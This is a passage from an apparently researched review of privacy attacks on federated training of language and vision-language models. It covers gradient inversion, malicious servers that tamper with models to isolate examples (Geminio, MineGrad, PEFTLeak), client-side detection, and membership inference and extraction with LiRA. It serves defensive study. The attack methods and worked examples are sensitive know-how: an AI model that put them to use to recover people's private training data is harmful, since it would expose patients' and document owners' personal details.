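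Rounding the gradients to 16 bits had a similar effect. With four passages, TIGER's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, but DAGER's fell to zero. The drop to zero conflicts with *DAGER*, which reports scores above 99 on 16-bit Llama 3 models. The two studies used different models and may have rounded different parts of the calculation.

TIGER is still limited by the model's hidden dimension and requires the length of each passage. It also performs worse on encoders. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, it scored 90.8 for a single 16-token passage but 60.3 for a batch of 16.

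### Text next to an image

Gemma-3-4B can also process images, but Kalikman and colleagues gave it only text. None of these studies attacked a model processing an image and text together, so how effective the attacks would be on a vision-language model has to be inferred from how they work.

The leak from the embedding table should also occur in a LLaVA-type model if the client trains the table. The server would then learn which words occur in the question and answer. The image vectors come from the connector, not the table, so they don't add any words to that list.

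DAGER's first test should also work, because the question and answer enter the first attention layer as ordinary word vectors. But the image vectors enter the same layer and count towards the token limit, so only about six invoices fit in LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter model. Without images, about 170 question-and-answer pairs of 24 tokens each would fit. With LoRA, a single image has more tokens than the rank of 256 used in DAGER's own experiments.

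Rebuilding the sentences is the step least likely to work on vision-language models. LLaVA-type models usually process the image before the question, so from the second attention layer on, every word's vector depends on the image. The server would need the image vectors to test even the first word of the question. A continuous search like TIGER's could in principle adjust the image vectors along with the words, but each image would add 576 unknown vectors.

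Without this step, the server has only an unordered set of words. That may be enough to guess a short question such as "What is the total?", but GI-DQA, the attack on document images, needs every question and answer token in its correct position.

Captions in a CLIP-type model are probably easier to recover. The text network processes them separately, so image tokens don't use up dimensions or affect the word vectors. In CLIP itself, each text token draws only on earlier ones, as in a decoder, and DAGER works with any loss that depends on every token. The main obstacle is batch size. The text networks in CLIP's smaller versions have 512 dimensions, so a batch of 32 captions averaging 16 tokens each reaches the limit.

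## How realistic training conditions change the success of reconstruction

Researchers disagree about how much gradient inversion threatens federated learning in practice. Some think attacks recover images mainly in favourable laboratory conditions, such as a single small image, one training step, an untrained model and a server that knows the labels. Others think better attacks keep removing these limits. Dimitrov (2025), in *Testing Federated Learning Privacy Through Gradient Leakage Attacks*, argues that most early attacks were so narrow that they understated the danger. His thesis includes SPEAR, the attack described earlier that recovers batches exactly, and an attack on FedAvg updates.

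Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority concluded that inversion could expose patient information in the model weights, and the project went no further, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues. The project used tables of patient data, whereas most of the evidence in the dispute comes from image-only classifiers. None of the evaluations below tested a vision-language model.

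### Normalisation statistics and labels

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on the labels and the batch's normalisation statistics, neither of which clients have to send.

These statistics come from BatchNorm, a layer common in convolutional networks. It subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, and during training it calculates both from the current batch. A server without these numbers can use averages from earlier training, which give the wrong gradient even for the correct images, or calculate them from its own guess at the images, which starts as noise. When Huang and colleagues withheld the exact statistics, the best version of the attack lost some detail on a batch of 16 small photographs, and its reconstruction of a single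 large photograph was unrecognisable.

The label of a single image is easy to infer, but if several images in a batch share a class, the methods available in 2021 could not determine how many images belonged to it. Reconstruction got worse when the server had to infer the labels as well as the images.

Later attacks partly overcame the problem with BatchNorm. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) estimates each batch's statistics from the running averages that clients may upload. Valadi and colleagues calculate these statistics exactly when a client takes one local step. By default, the new running mean is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch mean, so the batch mean is 10 times the new value minus 9 times the old. In their test on small photographs, this method raised SSIM only from 0.030 to 0.054. Clients can block the calculation by keeping their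 running averages local.

This condition matters less for most vision-language models. Their transformers usually use LayerNorm, which normalises each token separately and keeps no running averages.

### Batch size, repeated classes and resolution

A larger batch means the server must recover more pixels from a gradient of the same size. Guo and colleagues derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error, with a term that grows with the square root of the total number of pixel values. Doubling the batch multiplies that term by about 1.4, while doubling the images' width and height doubles it. The proof assumes that the function the server minimizes has a single lowest point and no other low points where the search could get stuck. This is unrealistic for neural networks, so the limit is more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting results.

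Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels. Attacks on ResNet-18 worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but struggled beyond those limits. The images LLaVA-1.5 processes have more than 27 times as many pixels as a 64 by 64 image. But small batches occur in practice. *CENSOR* (2025) points out that some clients have only one or a few training examples.

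Images in a batch are harder to separate when they belong to the same class, because their gradients are similar. Guo and colleagues reconstructed batches of four small photographs with a PSNR of 22.0 dB when all four classes differed, but 14.0 dB when all were the same. In the second case, the gradient of one image had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that of the whole batch. A guess that resembles one image therefore already produces a gradient close to the one the server received.

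### Local steps and training stage

Reconstruction is harder when a client takes several local steps before sending its update. After one step, the server receives a gradient calculated on a model it has. After several, the update combines gradients from intermediate models that the server never received, usually calculated on different batches. Du and colleagues attacked a client that used the same four small photographs together in every step. The reconstructions' LPIPS, which is lower when they look more like the originals, rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Badiya and colleagues' attack on LoRA also weakened with several local steps and with larger batches.

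The server can imitate the client's steps accurately only if it knows the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. For clients making five passes in batches of 16, Guo and colleagues measured 14.9 dB with the correct settings, 12.2 dB with wrong ones and 11.0 dB without imitation. In Du and colleagues' tests, knowing the settings made almost no difference after ten batches. In many federations the server chooses these settings, although Du and colleagues consider them typically unavailable to it.

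Reconstruction also gets harder as the model trains, because different images produce more similar gradients. Du and colleagues attacked nine convolutional networks during 100 rounds of training. For one of them, VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. GI-DQA's recovery of invoice text also dropped sharply early in training. Clients that adapt a pretrained vision-language model skip the early, most vulnerable stage of training for most of its parameters, though a new connector or adapter may still start untrained.

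### A stronger attack on medical images

The best evidence that gradients still leak training data in realistic settings comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched poorly for images that fit the gradient, not because many different images fit it. On a small network, the older iDLG attack ended with noisy images whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's. Adding noise of 16 out of 255 brightness levels to the original images changed the gradient by less than 0.1, so closer fits existed and the search had stopped too early.

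The FedLeak attack makes two main changes to the search. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, since the smaller ones mostly add noise. It also calculates the direction of each adjustment at two nearby points and blends the results. If the two directions conflict, they partly cancel, and the guess moves less.

Fan and colleagues based their test conditions on a review of federated learning studies and software. They simulated 100 clients training ResNet10, a small image-only network pretrained on ImageNet. The honest-but-curious server had the learning rate and batch size, but not the clients' BatchNorm statistics or any information about what their data looked like, and it had to infer the labels. It attacked at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The table gives average PSNR in dB for clients that took one local step. ROGS is an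 earlier attack that uses a generative model.

| Images, 224 by 224 pixels for the medical sets | ROGS, batch of 16 | FedLeak, batch of 16 | FedLeak, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 16.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 14.5 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 11.3 | 18.4 | 16.1 |

On the tissue images, with batches of 16, FedLeak's PSNR fell to 16.7 dB after two local steps, 15.6 after four, 14.3 after eight and 13.6 after 12, which is about one pass through a client's 200 images. Three volunteers compared reconstructions with the originals, apparently in the 12-step setting, and judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions showed largely the same content, compared with 0.35% for ROGS.

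These scores may make the reconstructions look somewhat better than they are. Fan and colleagues compared each original with the most similar reconstruction, and tissue images of the same type look alike. A reconstruction could therefore match an original in colour and texture without reproducing the patient's cells.

The two sides also disagree about how good a reconstruction has to be to count as a success. In the test with volunteers, FedLeak's average LPIPS was 0.34, which Fan and colleagues present as a significant leak. It would be a failure under Du and colleagues' limit of 0.1, though that limit may not suit large tissue images.

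Fan and colleagues' results also conflict with two of Guo and colleagues' findings. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, clients with only one class of tissue leaked slightly more than clients with all five (a PSNR of 18.8 dB against 17.7 dB), perhaps because their labels were easier to infer. Deeper networks also leaked more, with PSNR rising from 17.7 dB for 10 layers to 18.9 dB for 34. Guo and colleagues, who used Geiping and colleagues' older attack, found that deeper networks were harder to invert.

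### Where recent evaluations put the boundary

Valadi and colleagues found that reconstruction can fail even under conditions close to those of a laboratory. They attacked modern ImageNet classifiers after one local training step on a single 224 by 224 pixel photograph, with the label known. Only Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, produced a reconstruction with recognisable structure, and adding a second image turned it almost entirely to noise. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer similar to many CLIP image encoders, produced noise even with one image. Attacks on three object detectors also failed when clients trained them normally.

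Small design choices had large effects. ResNet-18 leaked images when BatchNorm came before each convolution but resisted reconstruction when it came after. Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image per setting and excluded attacks with learned priors, some of which have reconstructed images of this size from vision transformers. They also warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

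Fan and colleagues, by contrast, report a PSNR of 15.6 dB for a vision transformer with 32 tissue images in the batch. Valadi and colleagues did not test FedLeak, so their attacks may have failed partly because the search was weaker. Tissue images may also get a higher PSNR than varied photographs because their colours and textures are more uniform.

Guo and colleagues compare types of attack and reach a conclusion similar to that of Valadi and colleagues. Attacks that use ordinary searches need little extra information but perform poorly in realistic conditions. Attacks that use generative models depend on suitable training data or an unusual network design.

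The evidence so far suggests that an honest-but-curious server will recover few detailed photographs from clients that use large batches and many local steps. This does not apply to all the data used to train a vision-language model. GI-DQA recovered most of an invoice's text, though in conditions that favoured the attacker. DAGER succeeded on large batches of text, although Du and colleagues expected large language models to be difficult to attack.

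### One readable document in a hundred

An average can hide the clearest reconstructions. Suppose a server reconstructs 100 identity documents, 99 of them as noise at 8 dB and one clearly at 30 dB. The average is 8.2 dB, below the 10 dB that Fan and colleagues treat as revealing nothing meaningful, but one person's document is readable. Huang and colleagues therefore reported the best result as well as the average. For batches of 16 small photographs, the average LPIPS was 0.45 and the best was 0.18.

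A good reconstruction score can overstate how much private detail an attack recovers. Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks with recognisable outlines but the wrong time, and other pictures with the right background but without the numbers or text. They suggest that gradients reflect the features of a category more than the details of one example. For documents, a study should count how many names and numbers the attack recovers exactly, and how many people those details identify.

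### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

A generative model trained on faces produces a face regardless of the gradient the server has. Guo and colleagues demonstrated the effect by replacing the client's gradient with random noise. An attack that used a pretrained generator and the correct label still produced plausible images of the right class, so what looked like a reconstruction came from the label and the generator.

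*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026), a study of image reconstruction outside federated learning, defines hallucinated content as content that looks meaningful but was added by the reconstruction method and does not match the original. PSNR and LPIPS do not directly test for this. *HalluGen* (2025), on image restoration, distinguishes invented details that contradict the measurement from false details that are consistent with it. In gradient inversion, the measurement is the client's gradient, so a wrong account number that gives nearly the same gradient as the real one belongs to the second group.

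Generators are also less reliable on data unlike their training data. Du and colleagues got poor reconstructions of guitars in drawings and cartoons when they used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. Newer methods tolerate some mismatch but still need additional data or a suitable pretrained generator, according to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026). In *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025), images taken directly from a generative model lost fine detail, but an ordinary gradient search that started from those images preserved more of it.

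Researchers can measure how much the gradient contributes by repeating the attack, as a control, with the same generator and label but a gradient from someone else's image. If face-recognition software picked the client out of 100 similar faces in 40% of the real attacks and 38% of the control attacks, nearly all of the apparent success would come from the generator and the label. The generator's training data should also exclude every person in the test.

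Valadi and colleagues tested how much an attacker's prior knowledge helps by starting reconstruction from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. On small photographs, reconstructions from Swin-T were accurate at every noise level tested. With MaxViT-T, another image classifier, the result depended heavily on what the attacker already knew about the image. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, worsened from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image became noisier.

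Repeating an attack from different random starting points can also expose invented details, because they may change between runs. Details that stay the same are not necessarily real, since the generator may produce the same invention every time. For documents, researchers can print random numbers on the test pages. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, so a generator that was not trained on those pages is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance.

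## Servers that alter the model to extract data

Large batches and several local steps give clients some protection from a server that only reads their updates, but much less from one that also tampers with the model. An update depends on the model as well as the data, and the server supplies the model in every round. A malicious server can therefore choose parameters that keep examples separate in the update when normal training would mix them.

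### Keeping examples apart

In the earlier example of a mixed batch, the inputs were (2, 5, 1) and (4, 1, 3). Both units of the layer responded to both inputs, so each row of the gradient was a mixture. Suppose the server has instead chosen parameters that make the first unit respond only to the first input, and the second unit only to the second. A unit that doesn't respond to an input adds nothing to the gradient for it. With the same error signals as before, the client sends

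$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.5 & 0.5 \\ 2.4 & 0.6 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } W, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } b$$

Dividing each row by its bias gradient now gives the two private inputs exactly.

The server doesn't know the inputs in advance, so it needs many units that respond to different kinds of input, and some examples will still share a unit. If each of $n$ examples is equally likely to activate any one of $m$ units, the chance that a given example has a unit to itself is

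$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-1}$$

If each example in a batch of 64 is equally likely to fall in any unit's range, the server can expect to isolate 37% of the examples with 64 units in the altered layer and 94% with 1,024. To set the ranges this way, the server usually needs public data similar to the clients', but the attack in *No More Guessing* needs only the range of values that the inputs can take.

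### From added layers to downloaded models

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues applied this principle to images in *Robbing the Fed* (2021). Their server can change the model's architecture and parameters but otherwise follows the protocol. It inserts a small module near the start of the network, where the input is still close to the raw image, and recovers private data directly from the updates.

*Decepticons* (2022), by some of the same researchers, extended the approach to text-only transformers. Wang and Li explain in *Hear No Evil* (2025) that the Decepticons attack stops the attention layers from combining tokens, so each token's vector reaches the later layers intact.

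*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes an attack that tampers with a pretrained model before the victim downloads it for training. This makes the model's publisher a possible attacker, although someone still has to obtain the victim's update or trained parameters to extract the data. Most federations that train vision-language models start from a published model. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack recovered a large batch of images from a vision transformer. The attack only works if clients train the whole model, because it extracts the images from layers that adapter and LoRA training would freeze.

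### Attacks on adapters and LoRA

PEFTLeak, an attack by Sami and colleagues, works when clients train only adapters in an image-only vision transformer. The server alters the frozen layers so that they pass image patches through almost unchanged. It can then recover the patches from the adapters' gradients.

The main obstacle is that adapters have few units, and each unit can reveal only one patch. An adapter typically has between 1 and 64 units, while one layer of the full transformer has 3,072. PEFTLeak therefore makes different adapters respond to different patches. A transformer with two 64-unit adapters in each of its 12 blocks would have 1,536 adapter units. If the adapters are smaller, the server can repeat the attack over several rounds. Sami and colleagues report accurately recovering large batches from three datasets of small photographs, and conclude that training fewer parameters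 does not defend against this kind of server.

*MineGrad* applies a similar idea to LoRA. The server alters the frozen model and the LoRA matrices so that a different token dominates each column of the gradient of $B$. At rank 4, one matrix reveals four tokens, so four transformer blocks are enough for a 16-token sentence. On text-only RoBERTa models, the attack recovered such sentences almost perfectly. Across all five datasets, it recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens with batches of eight sentences and between 41.6% and 52.2% with batches of 64.

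With an image-only transformer, reconstructions of small photographs had an average LPIPS of about 0.20. The researchers describe them as close to the originals, but that average would count as a failure under Du and colleagues' limit of 0.1.

The attack in *MineGrad* is not designed to keep the model useful. The altered classifier assigns nearly all its probability to one class, whatever the input. *MineGrad* argues that this matters little because the attack takes a single round and the server can launch it early in training, when accuracy is low anyway.

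*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that preserves the model's accuracy. The server tampers with one adapter, at the embedding layer of a text-only language model. The adapter adds the same amount to every entry of a token's vector, and the normalisation layer that follows subtracts it, so the rest of the model behaves as usual. GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic with 84.5% accuracy under the attack and 84.7% without it.

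This attack also works when the client takes several local training steps before sending its update. Each unit responds to such a narrow range of inputs that usually only one example changes it. Later steps don't change that unit, so the server can still read the change in the client's update.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, using news, general questions, questions about medical records, and maths problems. The client trained on 800 examples in 16 steps, and the adapter had 2,000 units. The formula above predicts that 67% of the examples would have a unit to themselves, and the attack recovered between 53% and 80% of the examples.

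The quality of the recovered text depended on the client's optimiser. With plain gradient descent, the text was nearly exact, and its average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.95 or more out of 1. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.93. In one example, "Beyoncé" became "Beyoncy" and many small words were wrong, but the names of the places she had visited were recovered.

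Recovery was lower, between 25% and 74% for GPT-2, when the server prepared the adapter with a different kind of text. The rest of the model can use LoRA, but the altered adapter cannot, because low rank would lose too much of the stored text. The altered adapter also needs a non-standard activation function, which clients running their own training code would have to add.

### Searching a client's images by description

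The attacks described so far recover whatever the client happens to train on. *Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025) lets the server request particular images with a query in ordinary language, such as "Any weapon?". The attacked models were image-only classifiers, and the attacker used CLIP, a vision-language model, to carry out the attack.

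The server uses CLIP to score how well each image in a public collection matches the request. It then trains an altered classifier to have a low loss on images that don't match, leaving a high loss on those that do. Examples with a higher loss generally produce larger gradients, so the client's matching images dominate its update.

Suppose one image in a batch of 64 produces a gradient of length 100, and the other 63 produce gradients of length 0.1. Together the others add at most 6.3, so the total points in nearly the same direction as that image's gradient. The server can then run an ordinary gradient inversion attack as if the client had trained on that image alone. It sends the altered model only to the victim and trains a usable model with the other clients.

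Shan and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs, pictures of facial expressions and small CIFAR photographs. They mainly used ResNet34, with batches of 64. In one ImageNet batch, the request "Any weapon?" recovered all three weapon pictures, which showed a handgun, a rifle and a knife. The request does not have to relate to the model's task. In a batch of facial expressions, four people wore glasses, and a request for a person with a beard and glasses recovered only the two who also had beards. In another test, the brand name on a reconstructed watch was legible.

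A larger test divided 50,000 CIFAR photographs into batches and requested each of 100 categories by name, although the classifier was learning only 20 broader categories. With batches of 256, the attack singled out 65.0% of the images in the requested category, and 65.7% of the images it singled out belonged to that category. An image counted as singled out if it dominated the update, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between its final-layer gradient and the batch's. The test did not measure whether the server could reconstruct the image clearly. Two images can both meet this threshold only if their gradients are similar.

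The public images need not resemble the client's. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the two percentages, for different public collections.

| Images used to prepare the altered model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| CIFAR photographs, 20% as many as in the training set | 68.1% |
| CIFAR photographs, 5% as many | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | 64.4% |
| Caltech256 | 50.5% |

The attack works less well when a request matches many images. With batches of 256, reconstruction quality held steady for up to 16 matches and then fell quickly. Several local steps also weaken the attack, since each one changes the parameters the server altered. The attack still recovered a picture of a safe from a client that took 32 steps, training on 256 images in batches of eight, but the server had to assign a very low learning rate.

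Simple changes to the update were poor defences. Reconstructions stayed recognisable when clients set the smallest 95% of gradient entries to zero, and became barely perceptible only at 99%. Moderate random noise had little effect, and Shan and colleagues judged that enough noise to stop the attack would also destroy the information training needs.

They did not test a vision-language model as the shared model. A LLaVA-type model has a separate loss for each example, so a server might make one invoice dominate the gradient in the same way. Large batches would then no longer be an obstacle, but the server would still have to reconstruct the invoice from its gradient.

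### Whether clients would notice

Wang and Li argue that attacks that alter the model are not a serious threat in practice, because they cannot be both effective and hard to detect. Added layers are the easiest alteration to defend against. When a client loads parameters for a layer its own model does not have, common machine learning software reports an error or ignores them. This protection works only if the client defines the model itself, because an operator that also writes the training app, as is usual on phones, can add the layer there.

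Hand-designed parameters tend to leave patterns, such as many units with identical weights. SEER, an attack from 2024, avoids these patterns by training the altered model together with a secret decoder, and can extract one image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li point out that SEER relies on BatchNorm, which most transformers do not use, and that several local steps overwrite its changes to the model.

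Neither weakness rules out Geminio. It worked better on a vision transformer than on ResNet34, and it still worked after 32 local steps. Its parameters also look fairly ordinary. The largest was 1.64, compared with 0.35 in an honest model and at least 1,000 in two older attacks.

But Geminio has to raise the loss on the images it targets, and clients can measure that. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), each client keeps its own model from the last round it joined. When a new model arrives, the client compares the two models' losses and gradients on its own data, and checks the new weights for units that are too similar. In simulations with image-only classifiers, these checks detected Geminio, SEER and two hand-designed attacks every time.

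The checks sometimes raise false alarms. With 100 clients, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest rounds. With ten clients, the rate was usually near zero but reached 33.9% in the worst case, or about 68 of 200 rounds. Less sensitive settings reduced the worst-case rate to 4.1% and still caught nearly every attack.

These results support Wang and Li but do not settle the question. Carletti and colleagues' main experiments used the standard version of Geminio, although Shan and colleagues had already described a version that suppresses the telltale losses. Shan and colleagues also note that a server can target new clients, which have no earlier model for comparison. Carletti and colleagues have these clients compare against a random model, which is a much weaker reference. Phones that take part only once would be limited to this weaker comparison, while hospitals that join every round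 could use an earlier model.

Unlike Geminio, Shi and colleagues' attack barely affects accuracy, but its adapter contains repeated rows and unusual biases, which Carletti and colleagues' weight check is designed to detect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that an attacker who disguised the patterns would recover less data.

The weight check would need changes before clients could use it with LoRA. An honest $B$ matrix starts at zero, so all its units are identical and the check would reject it. Comparing gradients would add a lot of computation for a large model, because it takes two extra passes through the client's data. A client that trains for one pass would do roughly three times the computation.

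*Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of gradient inversion attacks, raises the different objection that taking control of the server is unrealistic because operators usually guard it heavily. The objection applies to outsiders, but not to an operator that wants the data.

### Comparing and publishing models

In both Geminio and Shi and colleagues' attack, the server sends the victim a different model from everyone else. Shi and colleagues' attack uses this difference to get around secure aggregation. Clients could detect the altered model by comparing short cryptographic fingerprints of the models they receive. They would need to exchange the fingerprints through a channel the server does not control, because otherwise the server could forge them. This is practical for ten hospitals but harder for thousands of phone users who don't know one another.

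A rule that every client must receive the same model still lets the server send the altered model to all of them. A server using Geminio would then have no clients left to train a usable model in that round, and any client that checked its losses could report a problem. The rule doesn't protect against a tampered pretrained model, because every client already downloads the same copy.

Publishing each model would let outside experts inspect it as well. Kalikman and colleagues note that malicious servers may be detectable when clients can audit the model or the protocol. Auditors could find repeated weights or a useless classifier fairly easily. A model like Geminio's would be harder to recognise because its loss is high only on certain images, and auditors would not know which ones to try. To check that the server had combined the updates honestly, auditors would also need the updates or their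 sum, unless the server could prove which code it had run.

Auditing the model or comparing the copies that clients receive would not expose the trainable positional embeddings described earlier, because they would look ordinary and be the same for every client.

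## What the shared and finished model reveals about its training data

Publishing each round's model lets outsiders check it for tampering, but also lets them analyse it. The finished model is the starting model plus every change the server made during training, and each change depends on the clients' examples. Those changes stay in the parameters even if no one sees an individual update.

An attacker may want to know whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), what the data contained (extraction), or whether the data had some trait unrelated to the model's task (property inference). The attacker could be another client or a user of the finished model.

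### Comparing a record's loss with the expected loss

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the model trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease. Finding out that a person's record was in the data reveals that the person has the disease.

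In the simplest attack, the attacker measures the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a fixed threshold, because training lowers the loss on training records. But some records are easy to predict and have a low loss even on models that were not trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that such attacks cannot reliably distinguish an easy record outside the training data from a hard one in it.

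The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, solves this by working out what loss to expect for each record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. It measures a score such as the loss on that record in every model, and fits one bell curve to the models that had the record and another to those that did not.
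3. It measures the same score in the target model and calculates how many times more likely that score is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose an attacker tests two invoices, one handwritten and one printed, and gets these losses:

| Invoice | Average loss without it in training | Average loss with it | Standard deviation | Loss in the target model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
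| Handwritten | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 85 |
| Printed | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

A fixed threshold would pick the printed invoice, because its loss is lower. LiRA picks the handwritten one, whose loss would be very unusual if the model had not trained on it. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art, provided the attacker can train enough comparison models. Training them would take a lot of compute for a vision-language model with billions of parameters.

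Another client can sometimes test membership without calculating a loss. If the clients train the word-embedding table, comparing successive shared models gives a list of the words they used. Melis and colleagues checked whether every word of a given review appeared in one of these lists. With two clients and batches of 32 reviews, 92% of the reviews that the attack identified as members were members, but with batches of 512 this fell to 62%. The attack never missed a member, because larger batches only add words to the list.

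### Why a high average score can mislead

Researchers often report an attack's AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier for chest X-rays. Here it is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Because it averages over all records, it can hide a serious leak that affects only a few people.

Suppose one attack identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, for an AUROC of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A second attack tends to give members slightly higher scores but is never certain about anyone, and its AUROC is 0.70. If both attacks may misclassify only 0.1% of non-members as members, the first finds about 10% of the members. The second finds about 0.9%, assuming the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width.

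The false-positive rate, the share of non-members that an attack labels as members, matters most when members are rare. Suppose a hospital's training data includes 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents. An attack that finds half of these members at a false-positive rate of 5% labels 500 people correctly as members and 4,950 incorrectly, so any one of these labels is probably wrong. An attack that finds only 10% of the members at a rate of 0.1% labels 100 people correctly as members and 99 incorrectly.

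Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate, the share of training-set members it finds, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, and their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful.

### Membership inference on vision-language models

Park and colleagues measured membership inference on a small LLaVA-type model after federated training. The model combined CLIP's image encoder with OpenELM, a 450-million-parameter language model. Twelve simulated clients trained rank-8 LoRA matrices in the language model over 30 rounds, with four clients taking part in each round. The clients trained the model either to caption MSCOCO photographs or to answer school science questions from ScienceQA.

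The attack measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions at the positions where it is highest. This uncertainty should be lower for captions the model was trained on. The test used 300 MSCOCO photographs as members (examples in the training data) and 300 NoCaps photographs as non-members. The server could attack either the shared model or a client's own model, which it rebuilds from the client's upload.

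In Park and colleagues' FedRand method, each upload contains only one of the two LoRA matrices, chosen at random, so the server has to pair it with an older copy of the other. The table compares FedRand with ordinary federated averaging (FedAvg). CIDEr measures how closely generated captions match human ones, and higher scores are better.

| Model | AUROC from images | AUROC from captions | ScienceQA accuracy | Caption quality (CIDEr) |
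|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, FedAvg | 0.546 | 0.702 | 81.5% | 111.1 |
| Client's model, FedAvg | 0.547 | 0.707 | 79.9% | 104.5 |
| Shared model, FedRand | 0.538 | 0.666 | 80.1% | 110.3 |
| Client's model, FedRand | 0.550 | 0.685 | 76.0% | 105.1 |

FedRand reduces the shared model's accuracy only slightly, but its privacy benefit is also small. It lowered the AUROC for captions by 0.036 for the shared model and 0.022 for the clients' models, while the standard deviations were between 0.026 and 0.038. The matrix a client hides in one round is also usually revealed in another, because a client joins ten rounds on average and the chance that it picks the same matrix all ten times is about 0.2%.

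Keeping more parameters private did not help either. FedPer, an older method that never shares the LoRA matrices of most layers, had an AUROC of about 0.70 on captions, and its shared model answered fewer than 45% of the ScienceQA questions correctly. Park and colleagues suggest that the few shared parameters fit each client's data more closely to compensate.

A bigger problem is that the members and non-members came from different collections. NoCaps mostly shows objects that are rare in MSCOCO, so a model might be less certain about NoCaps captions even if it had memorised nothing. The main comparison gives no score for the model before federated training, which would have helped to separate memorisation from the difference between the collections. It also reports only AUROC, which does not show whether the attack could identify any member with confidence.

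This flaw has affected other tests of vision-language models. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier benchmark whose non-members were newer photographs than its members. A simple classifier separated the two groups from the images alone, without querying the model under attack, with an AUROC of 0.949.

For a fairer test, they then trained a LLaVA-type model entirely on public data, so that they knew which images it had seen, and chose non-members from similar sources and the same period. Ten attacks, including several versions of the one Park and colleagues used, had AUROCs between 0.407 and 0.527. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best attack found 7.8% of the members, compared with 5% for random guessing.

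The lowest score, 0.407, came from the images used to train the connector. It is further from chance than the highest score, because reversing the attack's answers would turn it into 0.593. The image-only classifier could still separate that group with an AUROC of 0.583, so some difference between the collections probably remained.

These results do not show that a federation of hospitals would be safe. The model was trained on 665,000 conversations in its last training stage alone, and each example has less influence in such a large dataset. Miyamoto and colleagues did not test further training on a small private dataset or attacks that use the model's parameters. None of their ten attacks compared the model with others trained with and without the record being tested, as LiRA does.

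### Answers that document models memorise

Extraction does not require the attacker to have the record already. The strongest evidence for it in vision-language models comes from ordinary centralised training. Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, tested three models that answer questions about scanned pages: Donut, Pix2Struct and the 5-billion-parameter PaLI-3. They trained each on about 40,000 questions about real industrial documents, then tried to extract the answers:

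1. They took a training page and covered the answer wherever it appeared.
2. They asked the model the original training question about the covered page.
3. If the model still answered correctly, they asked a control model that had never trained on the test examples.
4. They counted the answer as memorised only if the control model failed.

When trained at the highest image resolution, Donut memorised 63 of 4,654 test answers (1.4%), including personal details that appeared only once in the training data. Across the models, most such details were names, places such as travel destinations, and the serial numbers of tickets or products. PaLI-3 revealed no personal information at its highest resolution, perhaps because its much broader pretraining made it less reliant on memorisation.

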